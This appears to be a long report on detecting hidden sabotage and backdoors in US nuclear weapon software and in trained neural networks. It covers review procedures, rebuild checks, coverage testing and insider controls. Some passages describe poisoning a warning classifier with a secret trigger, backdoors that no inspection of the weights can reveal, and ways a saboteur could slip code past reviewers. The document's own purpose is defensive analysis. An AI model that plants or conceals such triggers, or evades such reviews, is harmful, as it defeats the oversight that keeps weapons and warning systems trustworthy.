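# Ruling Out Hidden Sabotage Functions in Nuclear Weapon Software and in Trained Neural Networks

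## What it means to rule out a hidden function

Nuclear weapon software consists of the programs that carry, check or act on orders to arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. In the United States it works alongside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which the president directs nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many of its parts began as analog equipment. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) notes that the military is only now converting them to digital technology, which adds speed but also new weaknesses.

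Each conversion puts more of the control over weapons into code. A hidden function is behaviour that someone who writes that code deliberately builds into a system and conceals from those who approve it. If the function stays inactive until a particular input or condition occurs, it is a backdoor, and that input or condition is the trigger. To rule out a hidden function, a reviewer has to show that the program does only what it is authorized to do, even if one of its authors meant harm.

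This is one part of what US officials call nuclear surety, which the Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.1G* (2026) defines as the safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons. Hays describes the underlying principle as the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work exactly as ordered, and must never work without the president's explicit authorization. Most of the difficulty for software reviewers comes from the "never". Four standards spell it out, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) has their current form. They call for measures to ensure that:

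1. A weapon in an accident or incident, or one that a crew jettisons, does not produce a nuclear yield.
2. Nobody deliberately prearms, arms, launches or releases a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. None of those steps happens inadvertently, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
4. Nobody gains access or takes action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps without authorization.

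The words about digital means are new. The older fourth standard required only adequate security, and the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, describes the standards as substantively unchanged since 1960. The revision takes effect only once the department and the armed services have rewritten the subordinate rules. The August 2022 version of the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) still has the older text.

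The software must protect what that manual calls critical signals, which are actions or transfers of information that intentionally contribute to readying a weapon for use or making it safe again. Authorizing, prearming, arming, launching and releasing all involve critical signals, as does the safing command, which puts the weapon into a state where it cannot detonate. A saboteur's code can therefore do harm either by producing a critical signal that no authorized person intended or by blocking a safing command that should have gone through.

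### Why testing cannot settle the question

"The missile launches after receiving valid codes" is a positive requirement. Testers know what to try: they can enter the codes on a test rig and watch whether the launch sequence starts, although one success does not prove that the system will work every time. "There is no way to launch without the codes" is a negative requirement. Analytic Design Laboratories, a company that proposed software tools for nuclear reviews, uses both examples and remarks that engineers conventionally call negative requirements untestable. A launch without the codes would show that the requirement is violated, but a test in which the missile does not launch cannot show that the requirement is met, because the test covers only the input tried and the requirement covers every possible input.

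The requirement also covers the whole program, including code that has not changed in years. Analytic Design Laboratories reports that reviewers have missed problems because they had not fully thought through how a change would affect existing code.

Some arithmetic shows how far short testing falls. Suppose that a program accepts a 64-bit value, meaning a string of 64 ones and zeros, and that a saboteur has arranged for one secret value to bypass the authorization check. There are 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all takes

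2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years.

A full year of such testing covers about 0.17 percent of the possibilities. A thousand rigs working in parallel would finish in seven months, but the saboteur can lengthen the secret with almost no effort, and each added bit doubles the testing required. The same thousand rigs would need around 10¹⁹ years to test every 128-bit value. The trigger could also be a date or a sequence of messages that are each ordinary, in which case the testers would have to try every possible history as well as every possible input.

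Random testing is still good evidence about accidental faults. If a trillion randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three inputs in a trillion cause one. That may be reassuring enough for a fault that is triggered by chance. The backdoor in the example responds to one input in 18 billion billion, so the same test would almost certainly miss it. Its low rate offers no protection, because the person who planted it knows the value and decides when to send it.

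All of this is black-box inspection, in which the examiner learns about a system only through its inputs and outputs. In white-box inspection, the examiner has the complete code or, for a neural network, all the weights. A reviewer who wants to rule out a backdoor needs white-box inspection unless the possible inputs are few enough to try every one.

### What there is to look at

A review of ordinary software naturally starts with the source code, the program as people write it. The 64-bit backdoor could be a single line there that compares the incoming value with a stored constant and skips the authorization check if the two match. A reviewer who reads that line can see both the constant and the skipped check, so finding the backdoor does not take 585 years. A careful saboteur would hide the comparison better, perhaps by spreading it over several harmless-looking pieces, but the reviewer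 would still be searching a finite text whose meaning people can work out. The Air Force's Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, an independent review that assumes possible malicious intent, relies on this kind of reading.

The weapon runs object code, the machine instructions that a compiler, itself a program, produces from the source code. Object code is much harder for people to read because the names, comments and structure that explain the source are mostly gone. A reviewer who is satisfied with the source therefore still has to establish that the delivered object code came from that source and that nothing was added during translation. A function can also be hidden in scripts, configuration files, data files or the designs of programmable chips, all of which the Air Force manual counts as software because each can change what a weapon system does.

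A neural network also has source code, but reading it reveals little about how the network will behave. The code mostly does arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does. To set them, a training program runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network may sort images or answer questions very well, but nobody has written down the rule it follows, so a reviewer cannot read that rule in the code.

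Suppose a neural network sorts radar tracks into missiles and harmless objects. Someone who could slip chosen examples into its training data, a method called poisoning, might teach it to label a track harmless whenever the track had one odd combination of speed and altitude. The source code would be the same with or without this backdoor, because only the weights would differ. The weights could even reproduce the 64-bit example, since a single unit with 64 inputs can be weighted so that only the one secret value pushes the sum over a threshold.

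White-box inspection tells a reviewer less about a neural network than about weapon software. She can have every weight, perhaps billions of them, and compute exactly what the network does with any input she chooses, but no individual weight has a meaning she can check against a specification. Researchers are working on ways to interpret weights, but the obstacles are theoretical as well as practical. Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no feasible inspection of the weights can reveal if certain standard assumptions hold.

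### Three claims that need different evidence

When a review ends well, it is easy to say more than the work supports. "The reviewers found no backdoor", "there is no backdoor" and "any backdoor could do no harm" are claims about different things, though they sound like stronger and weaker versions of one assurance. The first is about the result of the search, the second is about what the system contains, and the third is about what a backdoor could do.

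When reviewers find no backdoor, the value of that result depends on how often their search would find one that was there. Suppose the chance of a planted backdoor is 1 percent before the review. If the reviewers would catch one nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If they would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to about 0.5 percent. After a year of clean black-box testing in the 64-bit example, it is still 0.998 percent, so the result is almost no evidence against a backdoor. A report that gives the result without the detection rate leaves out the most important number, which somebody has to measure on code with known sabotage in it.

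The claim that no backdoor exists is about the program itself, and it needs an argument that covers every input. Exhaustive testing can sometimes supply one. A component that accepts a 32-bit value and keeps no memory of earlier inputs has only about 4.3 billion cases, which the test rig in the example would run in under five seconds. For anything larger, the argument has to come from the structure of the code, ideally as a mathematical proof. Such a proof is only as good as its statement of what the program may do, and a proof about source code does not automatically apply to the object code.

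The claim that a backdoor could do no harm depends mostly on the system around the component. In an example from the Department of the Air Force's manual, a signal to prearm a weapon passes through a component that converts it from one digital form to another. If encryption or a similar mechanism protects the signal, and the converter cannot interpret the data, then the converter cannot meaningfully alter the signal, and the manual treats it as having no safety impact on that signal. A reviewer therefore does not have to show that the converter is free of sabotage, and the same reasoning would apply if the converter contained something as opaque as a neural network.

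This protection works only if the receiver can check where a message came from and that nobody has changed it, and can reject an old message that someone recorded and sent again. Encryption also cannot force a component to pass a message on. A sabotaged converter could still drop a safing command, so the designers would need another way to make the weapon safe when the command fails to arrive.

### Where AI is entering nuclear systems

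In 2026 AI is entering nuclear work mainly through the systems around the weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and warns that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test the technology. The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). For early warning, the Pentagon plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data, and in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). The Air Force also wants a single AI interface to the maintenance data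 for its Minuteman III missiles (TechRadar, *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*, 2026). Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although some efforts continue, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). None of these accounts describes a trained network in the path of a launch order, and no known public record shows one certified to handle critical signals. That is weak evidence about what exists, because the military would have little reason to publish such a certificate.

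US policy keeps a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, which limits what a backdoored network could do directly but does less to protect the information that person receives. The Air Force manual traces critical signals forward from human intent, the point where an authorized person acts, and a warning network operates before that point. If that network hid a real missile track or promoted a false one, every critical signal that followed could still be properly authorized.

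## Written rules: how a nuclear software review looks for sabotage

The Department of the Air Force's public software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, describes how a nuclear software review is supposed to work. Four parties take part. A program office runs the project and is responsible for meeting the rules. The development organization writes the software, and a separate verification organization reviews it. The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides how strict the review must be, approves the choice of reviewers, and judges the results.

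### Three levels of review

The strictest level of review is the cross-check analysis. The next level down is the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), in which independent reviewers check that software meets its nuclear safety requirements. The lightest is regression testing, in which the developers rerun their own tests after an update that should not affect any critical signal, to confirm that it has not.

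| | Cross-check analysis | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the software do what it should, and nothing else? | Does the software meet its nuclear safety requirements? | Has an update disturbed the critical signals? |
| Assumed cause of defects | Accident or malice | Accident | Accident |
| Who does the work | Independent verification organization | Independent verification organization | The developers, or a body the program office names |
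| Procedures | Reviewers write their own, aimed at sabotage | Reviewers may reuse the developers' | The developers' own |
| Compiler and other tools | Reviewers acquire their own copies | Reviewers acquire their own copies | Shared |
| Comparison with a rebuilt program | Recommended | Recommended | Only to show that an update left critical code unchanged |

Only the cross-check analysis allows for malicious intent, so its reviewers have to start from what a saboteur would want the weapon to do and work back to the places in the program that could make it happen. They cannot simply concentrate on code that is complicated, rushed or poorly tested, as they could when looking for accidents, because a saboteur's code may be none of these.

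The safety branch uses a set of guidelines to assign each component to a level. A component should go through the cross-check analysis if it:

- originates a critical signal, or can alter one in a way that matters;
- checks whether a critical signal is valid;
- shares memory or a programmable chip with software that affects a critical signal;
- protects the weapon system from intruders or abnormal environments with no human involvement.

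A component of this kind goes through the analysis again if the developers move it to a different processor or rebuild it with changed tools.

The condition about shared memory guards against an obvious method of sabotage. Code that shares memory with a critical routine may be able to overwrite that routine's data, so even a logging function that shares this memory needs the same scrutiny as the routine that sends the arming signal. The extra review gives designers a good reason to keep the critical part of the program small. They can avoid it by putting the logging function on a separate processor or by using an operating system that strictly partitions memory.

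NSATE covers components that carry targeting or navigation data, components that pass on a critical signal without being able to interpret it, and much of the test equipment. Its assumption that defects are accidental is harder to defend for some of these. For example, the guidelines describe test software that checks for damage in the parts that make a weapon safe and could wrongly pass a damaged part. A saboteur might want that result, but an NSATE does not require reviewers to ask whether the error is deliberate.

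The sorting also depends on an earlier document, in which the program office traces every critical signal from the person who starts it to the function it activates. If the office misses a path, a component on that path may get a review that does not cover sabotage.

### The cross-check analysis, step by step

The reviewers first turn the certification requirements into broad safety objectives, break these down into specific requirements, and devise a check for each one. They must verify that the system performs authorized functions only when it receives authorization, "and nothing else". They must also develop procedures that "actively seek out sabotage".

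Suppose an objective is "no launch signal without authorization". The reviewers might turn it into the requirement that the routine that sends the launch signal runs only after another routine has confirmed the authorization. They would then find every place in the program from which control can reach the sending routine, and confirm that each path passes through the authorization check first. The negative requirement covers every possible input, but a program calls a routine from a finite number of places, and a tool can list most of them. The list is complete only if the program cannot reach the routine any other way, and several of the design rules deal with that problem.

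The developers may also have written procedures for finding sabotage, but the program office can give these to the reviewers only after the reviewers have finished their own, so a saboteur among the developers cannot steer the search in advance. The reviewers also keep their methods from the developers, and their defect reports should not reveal which check found the problem. If a defect looks deliberate, the reviewers must report it directly to the safety branch. The manual does not describe what sabotage looks like in code, so how well the reviewers search depends heavily on their imagination.

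Reviewers then read the source code, all of which should be "intelligible and easily audited", including code that a machine has written. Engineers often draw a diagram of a control system and let a tool turn it into thousands of lines of code. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, reviewers can use models and documents to understand the program but should not make them the sole basis of the review, because a saboteur could change the code without changing the diagram. The manual's wording is broad enough to cover code that an AI system writes.

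When the developers have modified certified software, the reviewers must also analyse every component that interfaces with it and look for effects on critical signals.

The manual lets developers use open source or commercial software only if they have the source code and have fully reviewed it. It exempts real-time operating systems, which schedule tasks with strict deadlines, if they meet separate criteria. For example, the supplier must have sold the system for at least five years and fixed defects in it at least once a year. A long commercial history is decent evidence that customers have run into most of the accidental faults, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no backdoor, because no ordinary customer would have sent the trigger. The exemption is especially important because the operating system often enforces the memory partitions that keep other code away from the critical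 routines.

Reading the source code does not show what is in the delivered object code, so the reviewers prepare to build the program themselves. They must obtain the compiler and other tools from the original suppliers instead of copying the developers' installation. This protects them from a compiler that someone altered at the developers' site, but not from one that was already corrupt when it left the supplier. The reviewers and developers should use the same products, because a different compiler would usually translate the same source into different instructions.

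With these tools the reviewers carry out the independent rebuild. They compile the source they have read and compare the result bit for bit with the delivered program. If S is the reviewed source, C(S) is what the reviewers' compiler makes of it, and D is the delivered program, then

C(S) = D

means that nobody added anything between the source and the delivered file. A hidden function could still be in the source, where the reviewers had a chance to see it, or in the compiler's translation, or outside the program altogether, in the hardware or in data that the system loads later.

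The comparison has to cover every bit because changing just one can reverse a decision. On the x86 processors in most desktop computers, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit could make a program that checks codes accept the wrong ones and reject the right ones.

Two builds can also differ without sabotage, for instance because some compilers insert the date or a folder name into the object code. The reviewers should therefore disassemble the files where necessary, translating the object code back into readable instructions, and compare the contents. They need an explanation for every remaining difference, because an unexplained one could be the hidden function. The Department of the Air Force manual recommends that developers design software to come out the same each time they compile it, which makes the comparison easier.

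Similar checks apply to the fielded program. Only the certified version may go into service, and a bit-for-bit comparison is one way to show that the fielded copy is identical to it. If a write-once disc carries the software, the developer must compare the disc with the original, using a different program from the one that wrote the disc. The weapon system must verify its instructions after loading them and before running them.

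The reviewers must do their final work with the production software on production-equivalent hardware, or on a simulation they can show is equivalent. The manual notes that running complex software is more likely than reading it to expose odd behaviour, such as two tasks that interfere only when their timing coincides. The normal tests must use data that represent real operations. A saboteur's trigger would probably not resemble those data, so passing the tests adds little evidence that the software has no backdoor.

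### How the design rules make hiding harder

The manual also restricts how developers write the program. Most of these restrictions would make sense for any safety-critical software, but some also give a saboteur fewer opportunities.

Code that never runs in normal operation is an obvious place to hide sabotage, and the Department of the Air Force forbids unused code. Developers must also fill permanent memory with code, data or a pattern that the system recognizes and handles safely, which leaves no blank area where a few extra instructions might go unnoticed.

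Programs may not modify their own instructions or those of other programs. Without this rule, the reviewers could approve a harmless routine that later rewrote itself. Hardware backs up the rule by making the memory that holds instructions read-only and the memory that holds variables non-executable. An attacker who sends data into the system then cannot make the processor run it as code.

The program must also occupy the same memory locations every time it runs. This rules out just-in-time compilation, which translates code while the program is running. Reviewers can then be confident that the instructions they examined at an address are the ones that will run there.

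Flash memory creates a related difficulty because it wears out with use, and many devices quietly move data around to spread the wear. The manual forbids this for data that could affect critical signals, unless the developer tests the method with every possible combination of logical and physical address. This is one of the few places where exhaustive testing is realistic. With 65,536 addresses of each kind, there would be about 4.3 billion combinations.

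New software must be in Ada, C or C++, and developers need permission to use assembly language, which is close to the processor's instructions and harder to read. Limiting the languages is only a modest obstacle to sabotage. C in particular lets a program write to almost any memory address that the hardware does not protect, which is one reason developers must also follow an accepted coding standard. A ban on global variables, which any part of a program can change, helps more because it forces routines to pass information in ways that a reviewer can trace.

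The lowest-level routines that start or pass on a critical signal must do nothing else, and must check the state of the system before they act. These rules make the search in the launch example practical, because the sending routine is short and any code that calls it stands out.

One design rule concerns the prearm unique signal, the pattern that represents the command to prearm. Neither the source code nor the configuration files may contain this pattern "in a directly usable form", and the software may assemble it only after an operator acts. If the operator's action supplies information that the program lacks, a hidden function cannot send the signal until a person provides the missing part. But if the program already holds all the pieces and only waits for a button press, a hidden function could skip the wait. The wording appears to permit both designs, and only the first would still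 limit a saboteur if reviewers missed the hidden code.

Other rules in the same chapters protect only against accidents. For example, the bit patterns for commands must differ in enough bits that flipping two cannot turn one valid command into another. This protects against electrical noise but not against a hidden function, which would send the correct pattern.

The manual's suggested safeguard against a failed safing command has a similar weakness. Designers can place a small device between the main processor and the critical functions to switch those functions off if a regular "keep alive" message stops. This works well if the processor crashes, but a sabotaged processor could keep sending the message while failing to carry out the operator's order to make the weapon safe. The device therefore needs its own link to the operator to protect against sabotage.

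### What statement coverage testing shows

Statement coverage testing is the Department of the Air Force manual's preferred way to enforce the ban on unused code. A tool records which statements of the program run during a set of tests, and the reviewers look at those that never ran. If a program has 20,000 statements and the tests run all but 40, each of the 40 might be dead code that the developers should remove, legitimate code that needs another test, or code that nobody authorized.

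This is an effective way to find a crude backdoor. If the saboteur in the earlier example has written "if the input equals this value, skip the authorization check", the statement that skips the check will not run in any ordinary test, so it appears on the list of unexecuted statements as soon as the first tests finish. The reviewers can then read the secret 64-bit value in the condition just above that statement, whereas guessing it could take centuries.

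The manual calls statement coverage a "conclusive method" for proving that software contains no unused code. Even if that is true, a backdoor can be in code that is used. The saboteur could put the comparison with the secret value inside a calculation that runs on every input and almost always gives the right answer. The list of statements that never ran would then be empty. A stricter measure, which records whether each condition in the program has been both true and false, would catch some of these backdoors but not one that uses arithmetic instead of a condition. Full coverage shows that each statement has run at least once, but it does not show what the statement would do with other values. Statement coverage is therefore of little use on a neural network, which runs much the same statements whatever the input.

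Developers can keep legitimate code that is untestable, such as a routine that handles a very rare hardware fault, if they document it. This category would attract a saboteur because everyone expects such code not to run, so reviewers have to read it line by line. The manual also recommends fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program many varied inputs. Fuzzing can shorten the list of untested code by reaching code that the planned tests missed.

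People can read every line of a small critical program, and a coverage tool can show that every testable line has run. A commentary in War on the Rocks is therefore too pessimistic about such programs when it says that nobody can check every line of nuclear software. It also says that nobody can check every combination of states the software could produce, which is correct if checking means trying them one at a time, since even 32 bytes of memory have about 10⁷⁷ possible states. Reviewers have to reason about whole groups of states instead, which is much easier when the software follows the manual's guideline to track the weapon's current state and allow only listed changes from one state to another.

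### Which steps are mandatory

The manual distinguishes between "shall" and "should". A program office that cannot meet a "shall" requirement needs an approved deviation, while "should" conventionally marks a recommendation. The steps of the review do not all have the same force:

| Step | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reviewers write their own procedures to find sabotage | Shall |
| Reviewers verify that the system does nothing unauthorized | Shall |
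| Source code is intelligible, even when a machine wrote it | Should |
| Reviewers acquire their own copies of the tools | Shall |
| Reviewers rebuild the program and compare it bit for bit | Should |
| Reviewers verify that a programmable chip's file matches its source | Shall |
| Reviewers verify that a custom chip is logically equivalent to its source | Shall |
| Final review uses production-equivalent hardware or an equivalent simulation | Shall |
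| The program contains no unused or self-modifying code | Shall |
| Developers measure statement coverage | "Preferred" |

The two "should" entries in the middle are important because reading unintelligible source proves little, and the rebuild is the only item in the list that connects the source reviewers read to the object code an ordinary processor runs. The rule for chips is firmer than the rule for programs, although the risk is much the same. The manual does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that exact rebuilds are difficult for old software whose original tools have disappeared.

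The Department of the Air Force clearly expects the comparison to happen in most cases, because requiring the purchase of separate tools would otherwise have little point. But an outsider who knows only that a program passed its cross-check analysis cannot conclude that anyone made the comparison.

### What is known about the rules in practice

A manual shows what reviewers are supposed to do, but it cannot show how they search for sabotage in a real program, how much time they have, or how many suspicious defects they have found. Their reports go to the safety branch, and no published figures are known for the detection rate or anything else. The detection rate determines how much confidence a clean result justifies.

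The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024), a rare outside view, examined how the Air Force certified the F-15E, the B-2 and the F-35A to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. It concluded that the Air Force had met all the requirements. But F-35 officials had struggled to interpret the manual's rules on the independence of reviewers, and the safety center accepted their software review only after correspondence about it. The Inspector General warned that unclear guidance could lead to "invalid or incomplete" reviews in future, and the Air Force agreed to clarify the manual by April 2025.

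This is evidence that even a large, well-funded program can have trouble applying the text. The summary of the evaluation covers whether officials completed the required tasks but gives no count of defects or suspected sabotage, so it doesn't show how well the reviewers search.

The promised changes have been slow to appear. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 experts from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government met for three days to rewrite the manual. A photograph caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) dates the meeting to June 2025, after the deadline, and says publication was expected later that year. In July 2026 the official publications site still had the March 2020 edition with the August 2022 change. The Department of the Air Force's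 *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), the policy directive that governs the service's nuclear surety program, does not mention a new edition.

### Rules outside the Air Force

The Navy has its own certification process. The National Strategic Research Institute's *NSRI, UNO Present Nuclear Weapons Certification Analysis to DoD Leadership* (2020) describes a study that compared it with the Air Force's and proposed improvements. A now-inactive handbook for naval aviation (NPFC, 1993) required that the malfunction or accidental operation of any single component not arm, launch or release a weapon. This rule addresses single faults, so a system could meet it and still be vulnerable to a saboteur who can change several components.

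The Air Force manual also does not cover some parts of an Air Force weapon system. The Department of Energy builds the warheads. The software it produces and qualifies for its own equipment needs no Air Force certification as long as the conditions of use and the development tools stay the same. The same is true of the National Security Agency's software for codes and keys. Air Force software must check the data it receives from such equipment down to the individual bit, which stops malformed messages but not false ones in the correct format.

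Many US warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s, before designers used much digital technology, according to the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026). The need to rule out malicious software therefore grows as engineers replace old parts with digital ones. The department's *Justification Memo DOE O 452.4B*, supporting an earlier version of its rules, already warned that organizations were trying to insert malicious software or components into the nuclear weapon supply chain.

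The Department of Energy's current rules include *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that defines nuclear surety. It requires a program called Nuclear Enterprise Assurance to keep weapon components and systems free of subversion, and leaves the detailed methods to other directives. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also requires the department and its contractors to set up programs for "digital assurance" as needed.

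The surety order sets numerical limits for accidents. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions. Engineers can support such figures with failure rates. If two safeguards fail independently, each in one accident in a thousand, both fail in about one accident in a million.

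The same calculation does not work for sabotage, because someone who knows about both safeguards can try to defeat both, and the two failures are then no longer independent. The main text of the order sets no comparable limit for deliberate acts, though some of its requirements are in a classified attachment. The order states that "prevent" implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed", but it keeps preventing unintended or unauthorized detonation as a primary goal.

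## Insider cases: hidden code by people with access, and the separation of duties

Organizations use separation of duties to keep one insider from defeating several safeguards. They divide a task so that nobody can do serious harm without a partner. In US nuclear work, this principle governs who handles weapons, who reviews their software, and who may study how an attacker could force a launch.

| Control | Attack it makes harder |
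|---|---|
| Two-person concept: nobody is alone with a weapon or critical component | One person tampers with a part, or loads an altered program, unobserved |
| Reliability screening | Someone with a motive for sabotage, or a weakness that others could exploit, gets access |
| Independent reviewers | The developers' managers press reviewers to approve the program |
| Waiting period before a reviewer can join the developers | The developers hire a reviewer to learn how to get past the review |
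| Secrecy about review methods | A saboteur designs code to avoid the checks |
| Direct reporting of suspected sabotage | Someone in the program buries the finding |
| Unauthorized launch analysis | An attacker combines weaknesses in several parts of the system |

### Controls on the people who handle weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the two-person concept. Units mark no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present for any task. Each must know the job's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly, because a partner who does not understand the work cannot stop sabotage. A unit must report a violation whenever a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering occurred. Only a two-person team may install tamper seals, and the people who store the unused seals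 may not install them.

The concept works less well for software. If one technician tries to load an altered program, the other can catch it only by telling it from the approved one, and the two look alike unless somebody compares the files or checks a digital signature. If the hidden function was already in the approved program, both technicians can follow every step correctly and still install it. The instruction covers units that operate, maintain, secure or move weapons and critical components, but the programmer who wrote the code may have worked at a contractor's office years earlier.

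Screening determines who may be one of the two people. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a background investigation, a review of medical and personnel records, an interview and a drug test. Supervisors then keep evaluating the program's members, who must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Warning signs include debt, unexplained wealth, dishonesty and unauthorized changes to computer systems.

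The manual's table of typical positions lists pilots, missile crews, maintenance staff, people who handle codes, and people who prepare targeting materials, but not software developers. Officials can designate other positions, including contractors' jobs, so the program may cover some developers, but the U.S. Air Force tells officials to designate only as many positions as the mission requires. In any case, screening is better at finding people with visible problems than at finding a capable saboteur whose finances and behavior raise no concerns.

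### Controls on the reviewers

Reviewers are also insiders, because they have the complete source code and know which parts nobody examined closely. The Department of the Air Force manual requires them to be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers. In software engineering, this usually means that the developers do not supervise the reviewers, control their budget or choose their methods. For managerial independence, the manual specifies that the two groups may not belong to the same company, and that two government groups may not share a boss below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A development manager with a deadline therefore cannot cut the review short or move a stubborn reviewer to other work.

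The program office chooses the reviewers but also wants the weapon system finished. The reviewers' independence from the developers does not remove this pressure to finish, so the safety branch's power to reject a reviewer is important.

A former reviewer must wait three years, or the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer, before joining the developers. If a program's last two releases were five years apart, the wait would be five years. Without this wait, a developer could hire someone who knew exactly what the reviewers look for, or could quietly promise a reviewer a job in return for leniency. The restriction covers only development work on the same program, so a former reviewer may immediately take another job with the same contractor. In that case, only a nondisclosure agreement prevents the former reviewer from sharing the review methods with colleagues.

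The waiting period also does not apply to a developer who joins the reviewers, even though that developer could end up checking code they had sabotaged. The safety branch could object when it examines the reviewers' independence, but a fixed rule would be more dependable.

Secrecy about methods has limited value because the manual is public. A saboteur already knows to expect source code reading, coverage measurements and probably a rebuild. Only a particular team's way of turning those steps into checks remains secret, and developers slowly learn that too, because every defect report shows them something the reviewers can find. A good review should therefore still work against a saboteur who knows most of the method.

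The reviewers must also protect the review from sabotage. They keep the source code, tools and procedures in a system that records each change in a way that the person who made it cannot later deny. This makes it harder for a dishonest reviewer to weaken a test or swap in a clean copy of the program. Reviewers and developers may share a laboratory, though not at the same time, if the program office can justify it and the government oversees the arrangement.

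Ordinary defect reports go to the program office, but under paragraph 5.2.2 of the manual, reports of suspected sabotage go directly to the safety branch at the Air Force Safety Center. This prevents an embarrassed manager from passing the defect off as a mistake and an accomplice in the program office from suppressing the report. But the rule works only if reviewers recognize that the defect is intentional, and a careful saboteur would try to make the hidden function look like an ordinary error. If the reviewers mistake it for one, the report goes to the program office, the developers repair the defect, and the person who planted it keeps their job.

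### The unauthorized launch analysis

A cross-check analysis examines particular software. An unauthorized launch analysis covers the whole weapon system, including missiles or bombs, launch platforms, control systems and support equipment, and examines how people could deliberately cause a launch without authority. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes this analysis as standard practice rather than a strict requirement, saying that one is "normally conducted" for each weapon system or launch platform once there is enough design data.

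The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) describes how its own version works:

1. Analysts map how energy and information flow through the system to produce a launch or release, which identifies the components that an attacker would want to reach.
2. They trace each of those components through its life, from manufacture to storage to the field, to find the places and times at which someone could tamper with it.
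3. They break possible attacks into the smallest steps that they can assess. For each step they judge whether it is technically feasible and whether the attacker could finish it before anyone intervened.
4. They assemble the steps into complete scenarios and estimate the risk of each.
5. A follow-up program tests possible countermeasures on paper, adjusts the ratings and ranks the scenarios again.

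The second step is especially useful against insiders. A guidance component might be well protected at a missile base but poorly protected at a repair depot, where a technician is alone with it for a week. A review of only the finished weapon would miss this weakness. The method can also reveal a danger spread over several components, such as a maintenance program that is harmless until someone alters the cable it communicates with.

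These studies are almost instructions for an attack, so the U.S. Air Force separates the people who write and read them from the people who handle the weapons. A company that built or supplied any part of the system may not conduct or advise on the study. Bidders for the work may not see earlier studies. Anyone who gains access to the findings is permanently barred from two-person teams that operate or maintain the weapons, and must accept this in writing beforehand. People who want to keep those duties can decline access without penalty.

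The Department of Defense applies the same prohibition to people with access to Sigma 14, a category of information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and cause an unauthorized detonation. The people who know most about defeating the safeguards should therefore never be on a team that handles a weapon.

None of these documents guarantees complete protection. The Department of Defense manual states that the chance of an unauthorized launch "cannot be completely eliminated", and the U.S. Air Force says that removing a threat entirely is rarely feasible or affordable.

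There is no known public record of anyone planting a hidden function in nuclear weapon software. Cases from other fields show what insiders have done and which of these controls would have stopped them.

### General Dynamics: code that one person could install

Michael Lauffenburger was a programmer at General Dynamics, a defense contractor in San Diego that built the Atlas rocket. In 1991 he planted a logic bomb, a piece of code that does damage when some condition is met. According to the indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *Programmer Held in Alleged Sabotage Plot*, he called the program "Cleanup". It would have destroyed a database of rocket components, deleted a set of programs the company used to answer government requests, and then deleted itself. It would not have affected the design or manufacture of the rocket.

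According to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1991), Lauffenburger set the program to run and resigned, and investigators believed he hoped the company would rehire him as an expensive consultant to deal with the damage. Stars and Stripes (1992) reports that a co-worker found the code by chance in early May, about three weeks before it was set to run on May 24. Lauffenburger pleaded guilty to attempted computer tampering and received three years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

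The newspaper accounts don't mention the code passing any review. Lauffenburger apparently had enough access to install it himself, so the most important control would have been a two-person rule for software, under which nothing runs until a second programmer has read and approved it. He would have had trouble justifying "Cleanup" to anyone who read what it deleted. Screening might also have helped, because the Los Angeles Times calls him disgruntled, but many employees are unhappy with their pay and very few of them plant logic bombs.

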